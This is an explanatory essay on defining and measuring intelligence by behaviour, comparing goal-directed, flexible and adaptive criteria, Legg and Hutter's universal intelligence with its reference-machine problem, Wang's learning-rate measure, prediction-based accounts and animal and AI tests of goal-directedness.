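# Measuring intelligence in AI systems as goal-directed, flexible and adaptive behaviour

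## What it means to define intelligence by behaviour

Intelligence has no agreed definition. Psychologists mostly study it by testing people, animal behaviour researchers look at what different species can do, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) often compare machines with humans. A behavioural definition is one way to apply the same standard to people, animals and machines. It refers only to what a system does, not to what it is made of, how it works inside or whether it is conscious. In one common version, a system is intelligent to the extent that its behaviour serves goals, adapts suitably when circumstances change, and improves with experience.

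The approach is older than the field of AI. *Behavior, purpose and teleology* (1943) described the behaviouristic study of an object as examining its output (any change it produces in its surroundings) and how that output relates to its input (any outside event that modifies the object). AI adopted much of this attitude. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on game-playing AI, the field has traditionally focused more on behaving intelligently than on what it is to be intelligent, and has treated the method as secondary. The book adds that this separation has loosened somewhat, since neural networks are inspired by biology.

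### Three systems seen from outside

A thermostat switches a heater on when the room falls below a set temperature and off when it is warm enough. A chess program receives a position and returns a move, usually a strong one. A language-model agent is a large language model (a program trained on text to predict what comes next) connected to software that lets it work through a task in steps. It reads a request, searches the web or runs code, reads the result, and continues from there.

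Suppose an observer has only a long record of each system's inputs and outputs. The thermostat's record shows that the heater runs whenever the room drops below 20 degrees. The chess program's record shows that it beats most opponents and that its moves depend on theirs. The agent's record shows that it books trains and repairs software, and that it sometimes gives up or makes something up. In each case the observer reconstructs a *policy*, the rule by which a system chooses an action in each situation. A policy π gives a probability π(d | s) for each decision d in each situation s, so the rule can be probabilistic. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) give the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of a small grid, with cheese either to its left or to its right, and moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8.

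The thermostat's policy fits on one line, but nobody could write out the chess program's policy, let alone the agent's, so an observer sees only a sample of each. A behavioural definition still applies to the whole policy. If two systems have the same policy over the same situations, they get the same verdict, however different they are inside.

With the agent, it is not obvious what system the observer is watching. Harding and Sharadin point out in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that the core of a language model is a function that turns a list of word-pieces into a score for every possible next word-piece. That function cannot book a train by itself. It needs software to split up the text and pick the next piece, and commercial products add hidden instructions, content filters and links to other programs. The *harness* is the software around a model that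 controls what information it receives, what it retains and what it can use during a test. Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary between model and surroundings as largely a convention, since whatever stays fixed across all evaluations may as well count as part of the model. But where the boundary is drawn can determine whether an agent has learned something. An agent that reads a file of yesterday's notes and avoids yesterday's mistake has learned if the file is part of the system, but if the file is outside it, an unchanged function has only received a longer input.

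### Four features of intelligent behaviour

In *Intelligent Behaviour*, the philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo (2022) turned the general idea into a working test, under which a system is intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough, general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive. These four words have similar everyday meanings, so it helps to see what each one excludes.

Behaviour is *goal-directed* when it is appropriate in light of goals that the system plausibly has. A mouse that goes to whichever side has the cheese behaves in this way, but a mouse that always goes left does not, even though it gets the cheese half the time. The cheese's location makes no difference to what the second mouse does, so the goal of getting cheese doesn't explain its behaviour. The thermostat resembles the first mouse, at least on the surface. The definition depends heavily on judging which goals are plausible,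 because a record of a system's inputs and outputs doesn't include its goals.

*Flexible* behaviour changes appropriately when circumstances are changed, new or uncertain. For example, an agent asked to book a train might find that the line is closed and propose a coach instead. A thermostat is much less flexible. If somebody leaves a window open, it keeps heating the room all night, because it responds only to temperature, the one quantity its makers designed it to follow. Coelho Mollo treats flexibility as a matter of degree, so even switching on when the room gets cold counts as slightly flexible. Variation alone is not enough, or a program that acted at random would be the most flexible of all.

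Behaviour is *adaptive* when it changes appropriately in light of the system's own past interactions with the world, whereas flexibility concerns the system's current situation. An agent that tries a command, gets an error and uses a different command next time is adaptive to that extent. A worn thermostat that switches later each winter is not adaptive, because its history changes its behaviour but not appropriately. Nor is a chess program that keeps falling into the same trap, even if its engineers study the lost games and release a better version, because people did the learning. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) makes this explicit in its own definition, which requires the system to make the relevant decisions itself, without outside human intervention, and to be able to revise them without retraining. The definition also requires that adjusting to one task not ruin the system's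 competence at others.

That leaves *generality*, which means behaving appropriately across many different tasks and circumstances. A language-model agent that drafts letters and repairs spreadsheets has a fair amount of it. Coelho Mollo's example of a system that falls just short is one that recognises objects in widely varying scenes, because its task stays the same. A system that performs well only on one kind of task is a *narrow system*, and the standard example is a chess program. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) cites Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, as a machine designed exclusively for chess and incapable of anything else.

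A system is narrow only in comparison with something else. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, agree that no chess program could find its way to city hall, but note that human plans would quickly fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. There are very many possible goals and environments, and they see no non-arbitrary way to count and weight them. If they are right, an evaluator can say that the agent is more general than the chess program on nearly any sensible count, but should not expect a single number for how general it is.

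### Why the account refers only to behaviour

Coelho Mollo's argument for focusing on behaviour starts from five desiderata, conditions that a notion of intelligence should meet if several sciences are to share it.

- **Species-neutrality.** The notion should not favour one species in advance. Tests of language or formal logic build in the things that humans happen to be good at.
- **Origin-neutrality.** It should not favour evolved systems over designed ones, or the reverse.
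- **Multiple realisability.** It should leave open that quite different mechanisms, physical or organisational, can produce intelligence.
- **Epistemic distinctiveness.** It should do explanatory work that no neighbouring notion already does.
- **Responsiveness to scientific practice.** It should refine the ways in which scientists already use the word, without discarding them wholesale.

The three neutrality conditions, about species, origin and mechanism, rule out requirements that would exclude systems regardless of how they behave. Requiring a cerebral cortex would exclude the octopus, requiring natural selection would exclude every machine, and requiring rule-governed symbols may exclude neural networks. Without such requirements, a definition has little to draw on except what systems do. Behaviour is also fairly easy to observe, although Coelho Mollo concedes that it is harder to classify.

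This argument only rules out deciding in advance that intelligence requires one particular mechanism. Research might still discover that some particular internal organisation is necessary, and Coelho Mollo accepts that the condition of multiple realisability would then have to be dropped. The behavioural account therefore leaves the question of mechanism for later, which seems reasonable because nobody can answer it yet.

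A purely behavioural account of intelligence still requires more than a record of inputs and outputs. Coelho Mollo acknowledges that one can judge whether behaviour is general, flexible or adaptive only in light of a system's needs and goals, its bodily capacities and its surroundings. The thermostat with the open window, for example, controls a heater but has no means of closing a window. An observer who did not know this could not tell whether the thermostat was inflexible or unable to close the window. The additional facts an observer needs concern the system's situation rather than its inner mechanism, so the neutrality conditions still hold.

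The other two desiderata influence what the account includes. Epistemic distinctiveness requires it to distinguish intelligence from cognition and rationality. Coelho Mollo understands cognition broadly, as a family of internal processes that includes perception, memory and even rigid habits, and rationality more narrowly, as conduct or reasoning that meets some standard of optimality. The word "intelligent" would add nothing if it applied to everything cognitive. This is the main reason Coelho Mollo prefers a conservative view, with a vague threshold for counting as intelligent, to a liberal one on which almost everything is at least slightly intelligent.

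The four features come from the requirement that a definition be responsive to scientific practice. Coelho Mollo cites *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which gathers some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and reports that many proposed definitions mention at least one of the four features and often several. This agreement is real but loose. The collection also contains Edwin Boring's remark that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure, and Lewis Terman's definition of it as the ability to think abstractly, which no observer could apply without a theory of how abstract thinking shows in behaviour. The four features were selected from scientific usage with the neutrality conditions in mind.

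### A working test with vague terms

A strict definition gives necessary and sufficient conditions. A triangle, for example, is a plane figure with three straight sides, and one such figure that was not a triangle would prove the definition wrong. Coelho Mollo doubts that most interesting scientific concepts have strict definitions and instead offers an *operational characterisation*, which is a working test for applying a concept. The test may fail in odd cases and is not meant to state the concept's essence. The four features are symptoms of intelligence in the way that a rash is a symptom of measles. A rash is good evidence of the disease, even though some patients never develop one.

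The difference shows in how one treats counterexamples. People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost wholly paralysed, so they display hardly any of the behaviour on the list, yet nobody concludes that they lack intelligence. Coelho Mollo answers that in such cases we rely on other grounds, for instance that the person belongs to a kind that typically behaves intelligently. The same answer covers the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that converses by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. An operational characterisation would fail if it proved useless for sorting real systems and those we can realistically expect, which makes it rather hard to refute. It is fair to set aside a counterexample when the laws of nature forbid the machine, but evasive to do so when the machine is a product already on sale.

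The phrase "often enough" is deliberately vague. It excludes cases where a system does the right thing once or twice and coincidence is the better explanation, but it sets no minimum success rate because no single rate would suit every case. A rate of 95 per cent would be very good for a chess program but dangerously low for an autopilot. "Appropriate" is left open for a similar reason, since what suits a system depends on its goals and what it can do about them. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, another recent work, also avoids a fixed threshold. Its definition applies to "a substantive fraction of the decisions" that govern a system's behaviour, which is deliberately a matter of degree because no real system makes all of those decisions for itself.

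Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, judges definitions by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to the everyday concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. On exactness, Chen warns against definitions that rely on words like "broad" or "complex", which readers can interpret as they please. A definition that requires a system to succeed "often enough" would do badly by that standard. It is sensible to leave such words vague in the general definition and make them exact in each test. Before running a test, the evaluator writes down the goal, the responses that will count as appropriate, and the number of successes required, so that they can't choose the verdict after seeing the results.

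### What a system does and what it can do

A record of behaviour shows what a system did, but people who ask about intelligence often want to know what it could have done. *Capability* is what a system can do when it makes full use of its abilities. Harding and Sharadin say, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They use the quotation marks to avoid assuming that language models are agents. Coelho Mollo's characterisation can accommodate capability because it can cover dispositions to behave as well as actual behaviour.

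In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) distinguish a system's capabilities from its propensities, which are its tendencies to behave in particular ways. In their model, more capability never lowers the chance of success, but a propensity that is too strong or too weak can lower it. One of their examples is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500, which have average payoffs of $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, even though both may be able to do the arithmetic. When the researchers tested six families of language models, capabilities and propensities together predicted performance better than either did alone.

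A system's failure is ambiguous to an observer. A chess program that keeps losing may be weak, or it may be a strong program on its easiest setting. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the same problem for goals, since an agent that consistently fails to reach a goal may have that goal but lack the capability to reach it.

### The feature that the short formula omits

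A *thin definition* has few, undemanding conditions, so many systems meet it. The common three-part definition of intelligence (goal-directed, flexible and adaptive behaviour) leaves out generality, and much of the dispute over whether behavioural definitions are too thin is about this omission.

Defining intelligence as goal-directed, flexible and adaptive behaviour has precedents in AI textbooks. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 1.1*, teach that an agent acts intelligently if its actions suit its goals and circumstances, it adapts when either changes, it learns from experience, and it chooses well within the limits of what it can perceive and compute. These criteria do not include generality. Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions includes a nearly identical sentence from a 1998 textbook by Poole and others. It also includes Legg and Hutter's own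 definition, which measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and so makes generality central but only implies learning.

An ordinary thermostat doesn't meet even the short definition of intelligence as goal-directed, flexible and adaptive behaviour, because it never learns. A thermostat that learns the household's routine over a few weeks and stops heating an empty house does meet it, since it serves a goal, adjusts to changes and improves with experience. A chess program that learns from its own games does the same within chess. Western University's *Is Generative Artificial Intelligence Intelligent?* accepts that a system with a single function must have some intelligence if it performs that function flexibly and adaptively. Its definition is intentionally deflationary. Amii's *What is Intelligence?* takes a similar idea further, treating anything trained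 as having the goal of reducing its error, so that even simple regression models, which fit a curve to data, become candidates. If the definition also requires generality, it excludes the regression model, the learning thermostat and the chess program but not the language-model agent, even though the behaviour of these systems hasn't changed.

A definition of intelligence can require some generality without using the word "general". Poole and Mackworth require flexibility to changing *goals* as well as changing environments, and a system can meet that condition only if it can pursue more than one goal. A chess program that can only be set to win at chess fails it. A thermostat meets it only in the sense that someone can change its target temperature.

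## Choosing a definition that can be tested

Before comparing the learning thermostat, the chess program and the language-model agent, an evaluator has to decide whether to report one score or several. A single score would rank any two systems. A profile of separate scores for goal-directedness, flexibility and adaptivity might show that one system learns faster while another copes better with surprises. The choice depends partly on the definition of intelligence, because the evaluator would measure total reward under one definition, improvement over time under another, and the accuracy of predictions under a third.

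### Adding up reward across environments

The best-known proposal for measuring intelligence with a single number is universal intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) used ten definitions of human intelligence to arrive at an informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turned it into a formula.

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. They use rewards because a tester can't explain a goal in words to every machine, just as a trainer can't explain one to a dog. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always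 to guess one, which wins half the time. If each coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, guessing two wins 81 per cent of the time, and an agent that keeps track of the results will eventually switch to that guess.

The formula for an agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- **Υ(π)** (upsilon) is the score of the agent, and π is the agent's policy.
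- **μ** is an environment, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward after everything that has happened so far.
- **E** contains every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The length depends on which computer runs the program, so the tester has to pick one, called the *reference machine*.
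- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

The environments need different weights because there are infinitely many of them and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but 58 would be the wrong answer on an intelligence test. Under this weighting, agents that prefer simple explanations do better on average.

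Deep Blue scores very low under this measure because it only plays chess, which takes a fairly long program to describe. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations would score higher, because it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere. But the measure gives extreme weight to simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost completely on its performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. In the formula, the "wide range" of environments in the informal definition is therefore mostly a range of very simple ones.

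### How the weights decide the ranking

An invented example with three environments shows how much depends on the reference machine. Two of the environments come from Legg and Hutter's examples. In the alternation game, the agent is rewarded whenever it does something different from last time. In the slide game, it must give up a small reward now to climb a slide and earn a larger reward on the way down. The third environment is chess. The two agents are a simple general learner and a chess program that acts almost at random in the other two environments.

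| Environment | Weight on machine A | Weight on machine B | Learner's expected reward | Chess program's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation game | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Slide game | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Chess | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

On machine A, the learner scores 0.4 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.55, and the chess program scores 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.125 = 0.275. Machine B has the rules of chess built in, so the program for chess is one bit long, while the program for the alternation game is three bits long. On machine B, the learner scores 0.25 and the chess program scores 0.575, so the ranking reverses even though neither agent's behaviour has changed.

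A theorem limits how much the choice of reference machine can change an environment's complexity, but it does not prevent this reversal. The change is at most a fixed number of bits, because one machine can run a program that imitates the other. In the example the limit is two bits. A two-bit difference hardly matters for the complexity of a very long string, but it can multiply or divide a weight by four, which was enough to reverse the ranking.

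Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the relative intelligence of agents can depend on the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be if nothing restricts the choice of machine. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run and that gets the highest possible score when it uses the same reference machine as the test. Their version of the measure gives later rewards less weight instead of capping the total. Consider an environment in which one first action leads to full reward forever and the other to none. A tester can choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight, so that every agent's first action puts its score either above 0.999 or below 0.001.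 To give AIXI the low score, the tester picks the version of the environment in which AIXI's first action leads to no reward.

The choice of reference machine can also raise a policy's score. For any policy that a computer could run, including one that does nothing, Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine on which that policy scores almost as high as any agent can. The machine gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the chosen policy and never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

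Nobody would choose these machines in practice, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. But no one has managed to define which machines are natural, so the choice can't simply be restricted to those. One attempt sought a stable distribution over machines based on how easily they can simulate one another, but no such distribution exists. Requiring the machine to be easy to simulate on some standard machine only moves the choice to the standard machine, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also notes. The result means that the mathematics can't supply the weights, so the tester has to defend them on other grounds, such as what the systems are for. It doesn't imply that sensible testers would disagree wildly about Deep Blue.

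Even with an agreed machine, nobody can compute the score exactly. Confirming that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can determine whether a program that is still running will ever stop. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Legg and Hutter reply that they offer a definition, not a test. They compare it with the definition of randomness as the absence of every significant regularity, which mathematicians use even though they can check for only some regularities in practice. A tester could generate environments at random and weight the results, replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that also counts running time. Hernández-Orallo's C-Test already does something similar for letter puzzles such as "a, d, g, j", where the answer is m. However, subjects of the C-Test only make predictions and never act on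 an environment.

### What the single score combines

Universal intelligence makes goals explicit, since the reward defines what the agent should achieve. But it measures success at an assigned goal, not whether a goal explains the agent's behaviour. Flexibility and adaptivity affect the score only through the reward they bring in. In the coin game, an agent that notices the bias earns more, but an agent that guessed two from the beginning would earn more still without learning anything. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence, and would count a lookup table like Block's as highly intelligent if it performed well across all environments.

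How much learning matters also depends on how long the test lasts. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) describes a game in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 on each turn and receives that number as its reward. One agent always chooses at random. The other chooses 0 for the first 100 turns, then 1 until turn 5,000, and then at random. After 100 turns, the random agent has 50 points on average and the other has none, but after 5,000 turns they have about 2,500 and 4,900. From then on, they perform equally well. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a time scale by capping the total reward, so that each environment determines how much its early rewards count. The score can then reflect how fast an agent learns, but nobody can work out that speed from the score alone.

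Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, objects that an image generator has no clear goal, environment or reward, and proposes a different single test, under which a system is intelligent if, given examples of a concept, it can produce further examples that chosen judges can't tell from the originals, within some tolerance. A program that imitates a film studio's drawing style passes if people can't pick out its pictures. The definition doesn't require a goal or learning, and it involves flexibility only if the tester adds more concepts. Ng accepts that a species producing offspring expresses intelligence in this sense, which is a serious drawback of stretching the definition to cover image generators. Ng also separates a system's present capability from its ability to become competent at new concepts, so even with this definition an evaluator would want a separate score for each.

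### Measuring improvement instead of success

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang defines a system as intelligent if it can adapt to its surroundings with too little knowledge and too few resources to solve its problems perfectly. This means that the system has limited speed and memory, that new tasks can arrive at any moment and lose value if delayed, and that the tasks and new information can be about anything. A language-model agent rebooking passengers during a rail strike works under roughly these conditions, but a program that sorts a list does not, because it has a complete procedure and enough time to carry it out.

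Legg and Hutter rejected putting resource limits into a definition of intelligence. They argued that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain is smaller. Wang replies that every intelligence test has a time limit, stated or not, and that people don't usually regard checking every possibility as an intelligent way to solve a problem. The rat example is a good reason not to divide a score by brain size or computing power. But a tester still has to set a time limit, and should report it because a different limit could change the result.

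Wang treats adaptation as an attempt, which may fail. If an agent has found the 8.10 train reliable for a month, booking it again is adaptive even if the timetable changed overnight. Legg and Hutter give the example of a stranger who pays a player $10 for each "yes" but shoots the player on the thirteenth. Given what the player knows, saying "yes" again is still the intelligent choice. Legg and Hutter deal with such cases by averaging performance over many environments, whereas Wang judges the adjustment by past experience alone. An evaluator who specifies in advance which changes count as appropriate has to choose between these standards.

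Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a tester should measure S′(t), the rate at which a system's score changes with experience, where S(t) is its score on some set of problems at time t. A finished chess program that always scores 95 has a rate of zero, while a beginner that goes from 20 to 50 in a month gains 30 points a month. Wang's proposal resembles François Chollet's idea of measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills. People start with similar abilities, so a high score is some evidence that a person learns fast, but a program's high score may only show that its makers built the skill in. Wang therefore wants skill and adaptation measured separately.

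Wang's definition includes adaptivity explicitly and flexibility indirectly, since a system open to any task at any time must cope with the unexpected. Goal-directedness is not part of the wording and enters only through the tasks that the tester uses to calculate S(t).

Wang's definition also leaves out how well the system performs, which is Crosby and Shevlin's main complaint in *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They accept much of the definition but describe two kinds of intelligent system that it may exclude. A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely runs short of either. Bees, for example, navigate by landmarks, the sun, polarised light and a running record of their own movement. A "Fragile Genius" does something extraordinary but adapts badly, like a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably get fed or dressed. Wang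 allows a system to have all it needs for some tasks, as long as this isn't true overall. Crosby and Shevlin answer that an expert could be well supplied in every domain and still be intelligent.

Someone who measures only S′(t) cannot distinguish a nematode worm with a few fixed habits from an expert with nothing left to learn, because both have flat learning curves. Crosby and Shevlin suggest giving more weight to the difficulty of the tasks and to success at them, which means measuring S(t) as well as S′(t).

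### Measuring the accuracy of predictions

*Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction* (Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens, 2025) describes intelligent behaviour in living things as adaptive control guided by accurate prediction. It builds on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce its errors, either by revising the prediction or by acting on the world to make the prediction come true. Even a thermostat works somewhat like this if we treat the set temperature as a prediction, the gap between it and the real temperature as the error, and heating as the way to reduce that error.

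The thermostat lacks the ability to carry predictions over to new situations. Poth and colleagues illustrate this ability with the New Caledonian crow, which can bend a wire into a hook to reach food when no ready-made tool is available. They divide accuracy into trueness, or how close the average prediction is to the correct value, and precision, or how tightly predictions cluster. If one system's forecasts of train arrivals are right on average but often wrong by a quarter of an hour, while another's are always ten minutes late, the first has more trueness and the second more precision. A tester would measure both in familiar and new settings, and would have to name the environment along with the score, since Poth and colleagues regard intelligence as relative to an environment.

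Predictions are harder to observe than rewards. A rat that has learned a Y-shaped maze pauses at the fork before choosing, and researchers study what it may be predicting by recording neurons in its hippocampus. A tester who observes only behaviour sees just the pause and the choice. A definition based on prediction can still be tested if the system has to state its forecast or act before the outcome is known, but the test then measures the accuracy of those forecasts and actions and does not show what produced them.

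Poth and colleagues also use "adaptive" differently from Wang. They apply it to traits that help a system survive and reproduce in its surroundings, so a tick that drops from its plant when it smells a mammal is adaptive even if it has never learned anything. Wang counts only changes within one system's lifetime and explicitly excludes those produced by evolution. For artificial systems, Poth and colleagues treat persisting as analogous to survival, and self-copying or passing on information as analogous to reproduction. Taken literally, this might make a computer virus more adaptive than a chess program, because the virus copies itself.

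This account explicitly includes flexibility, as the transfer of predictions to new contexts. It also covers goal-directedness, through the idea of control, and learning from experience, through the correction of errors. It fits animals better than machines because an animal's need to stay alive gives it a goal. Poth and colleagues doubt that current AI systems transfer predictions well, partly because these systems produce an output for an input and then do nothing. That description fits a language model on its own better than an agent whose harness feeds the result of each action back to it.

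### A profile or a single score

A single score is useful to someone who must buy one system or award one prize, because it gives them a ranking. If the score is fixed in advance, it also prevents the makers of each system from pointing to whichever component it does best on. Psychology offers a precedent for a single score, since people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this correlation as the *g*-factor, or general intelligence. But the correlation was found in people, and Legg and Hutter note that a computer could get a respectable IQ score from a collection of special-purpose programs and be almost useless at anything else.

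A profile of component scores is better than a single score for finding out what is wrong with a system. Suppose a language-model agent and a learning thermostat both score 0.5, but the agent handles surprises and forgets its mistakes, while the thermostat steadily improves at a single task. The scores alone don't distinguish these cases, and both an engineer and anyone deciding whether to call the system intelligent need to know the difference. A profile also shows when a ranking depends on how the components are weighted. A system that does better on every component will rank higher under any set of positive weights. If each system leads on some component, as here, the ranking depends on the weights, and it is more honest to leave the two unranked until someone has a reason to prefer one component. Wang similarly expects comparisons of intelligence to order only some pairs of systems.

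A profile still has the weighting problem, because a flexibility score is itself an average over the changes that the tester happened to try. Trying every change would not help. Leike and Hutter prove that, across all computable environments, no policy does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. When two policies first choose differently, there is an environment for each choice that rewards it forever and punishes the other. One system can therefore come out ahead on every test only if someone has limited the tests, and that limit needs as much justification as the weights in a single score.

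A profile with separate scores for goal-directedness, flexibility and adaptability is a better starting point than a single score, because an evaluator can combine the three scores later for a stated purpose but can't recover them from a single score. The profile assumes that the three components can be measured separately. If they always rose and fell together, three scores would give little more information than one.

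## Deciding whether a system has a goal

To score goal-directedness, an evaluator needs to know which goal to score against. Often the system's maker or user can supply it. The makers of a thermostat know what it is for, and a user tells a language-model agent which train to book. But a mouse looking for cheese has no instructions, and an agent may pursue something other than its instructions, so the evaluator sometimes has to infer the goal from the system's behaviour. Philosophers, animal psychologists and computer scientists have proposed different tests for this, and they disagree even about systems as simple as a thermostat.

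### Persistence and plasticity

The philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for signs of a goal that an observer could check in people, animals and machines. A system's behaviour is *plastic* if the system can reach the same state by different routes or from different starting points, and *persistent* if the system adjusts when something threatens to keep it from that state. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* illustrates both with mammals' blood, which stays about 90 per cent water. When an animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water and its muscles change how fast they release it, which brings the blood back to that level.

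A thermostat shows both signs. It warms the room to 20 degrees whether the room starts at 10 or 15, and heats for longer if somebody opens a window. A language-model agent shows them if it tries a second booking site when the first one crashes. Persistence involves some flexibility, because the system has to respond differently to different disturbances, so a test of persistence partly measures flexibility too.

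Nagel preferred these outward signs, persistence and plasticity, to two alternatives, as Okasha explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022). One alternative requires a mind that represents the goal, which would exclude a tadpole developing into a frog. The other, which the biologist Ernst Mayr favoured, requires an internal program that encodes the goal. Nagel objected that people judge whether a process has a goal without seeing a program. Okasha answers that this confuses how we recognise a goal-directed process with what makes it one. An internal program might make a process goal-directed even if observers can judge it only by its behaviour. Persistence and plasticity could then still be evidence of a goal, which is enough for a working test.

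Reaching the same end state from different starting points and returning to it after a disturbance are weak evidence of a goal. A marble in a bowl does both, since it rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and returns there after a push. A pendulum does much the same in a gust of wind. Nagel didn't want to count these as goal-directed, because nearly every process that settles into equilibrium would then qualify. He therefore required the variables governing the system to be independent, meaning that any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment.

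Bedau tries several readings of this condition, and none works. If a system merely needs two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because temperature changes the band's length independently of gravity. If it needs two independent forces that restore the goal state, a steel pendulum hanging above a magnet qualifies. If the disturbing forces must be independent of the restoring forces, the condition excludes the blood system, whose restoring forces match the disturbance as long as the animal is healthy. Nagel's last version requires the system's own structure to produce this match. A governor (a device that regulates a steam engine's speed) meets this requirement, because disconnecting it removes the match, but the marble in the bowl also meets it, because smashing the bowl removes the match too.

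Bedau thinks the mistake is to describe goals without reference to value. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, find a source of value in systems that maintain themselves. An organism has to keep its own organisation going, so its actions can succeed or fail from its own point of view. They require a goal-directed system to begin an action in relation to a goal, compensate for disturbances, and end the action sensibly, by recognising success, persisting or giving up. A marble in a bowl does nothing comparable to beginning an action or giving up. An evaluator can also look for these stages in a machine, for example by checking whether an agent stops searching once it has a ticket. But requiring self-maintenance would probably exclude thermostats and most software regardless of how they behaved, which a behavioural definition is supposed to avoid.

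### Changing what the outcome is worth

A rat may press a lever because it wants food and expects the lever to deliver it, or out of habit, because the sight of the lever now triggers the movement. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that the same action can come from a goal, a habit or both, which makes the source hard to infer from the action alone. Persistence is weak evidence of a goal, since habits can also be very persistent.

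The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine defined goal-directed action more strictly. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* summarises their view that such action combines knowledge of what the action causes with the current value of the outcome, each of which has its own test.

*Outcome devaluation* tests whether behaviour depends on the outcome's value. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* describes a typical experiment. Rats learn in separate sessions to press one lever for food pellets and another for a sugar solution. The experimenters then let them have as much as they like of one of the two foods. Finally, the rats see both levers together for the first time, and neither delivers anything. They typically press more on the lever for the food they have not filled up on. The levers deliver nothing in this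 phase so that a rat has to combine what it learned earlier with what it wants now. If pellets still arrived, a rat full of pellets could discover during the test that it no longer enjoyed them and stop pressing for that reason.

*Contingency degradation* tests whether behaviour depends on the link between action and outcome. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a version in which an animal learns to press a lever for food, and then the food starts to arrive whether or not it presses. Animals then press less. Researchers can run both tests on the same animals. In *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat*, rats pushed a lever or a tilting device and had some retraining between the tests.

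The devaluation test also works with people. In *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning*, participants used a joystick to tilt a vending machine left or right and learned which direction produced which item. The experimenters then told them that one item was now worth fewer credits and let them keep tilting without seeing the results. Participants who still tilted equally often in both directions showed impaired goal-directed action.

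*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) adapts a test for habit to AI agents. An experimenter trains one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, until both respond to cues for rewards. The experimenter then makes one reward worthless, either by setting it to zero in a separate phase or by telling both copies that it is worth nothing, and tests them without feedback. If only the copy with long training keeps working for the worthless reward, habit is a natural explanation.

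The result can still be ambiguous. Schulz and Scheuber warn that an agent can solve such a simple task in many ways, so its behaviour is weak evidence of which one it uses. A language model's training text also includes descriptions of habits, and the model might reproduce the expected pattern from them. Results from people can also be hard to interpret. In an experiment by Gillan and colleagues, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for worthless outcomes more often than healthy participants did, but they also knew less about which response earned which outcome. Their persistence could therefore come from weak control by goals or from unusually strong habits, and psychologists still disagree about which.

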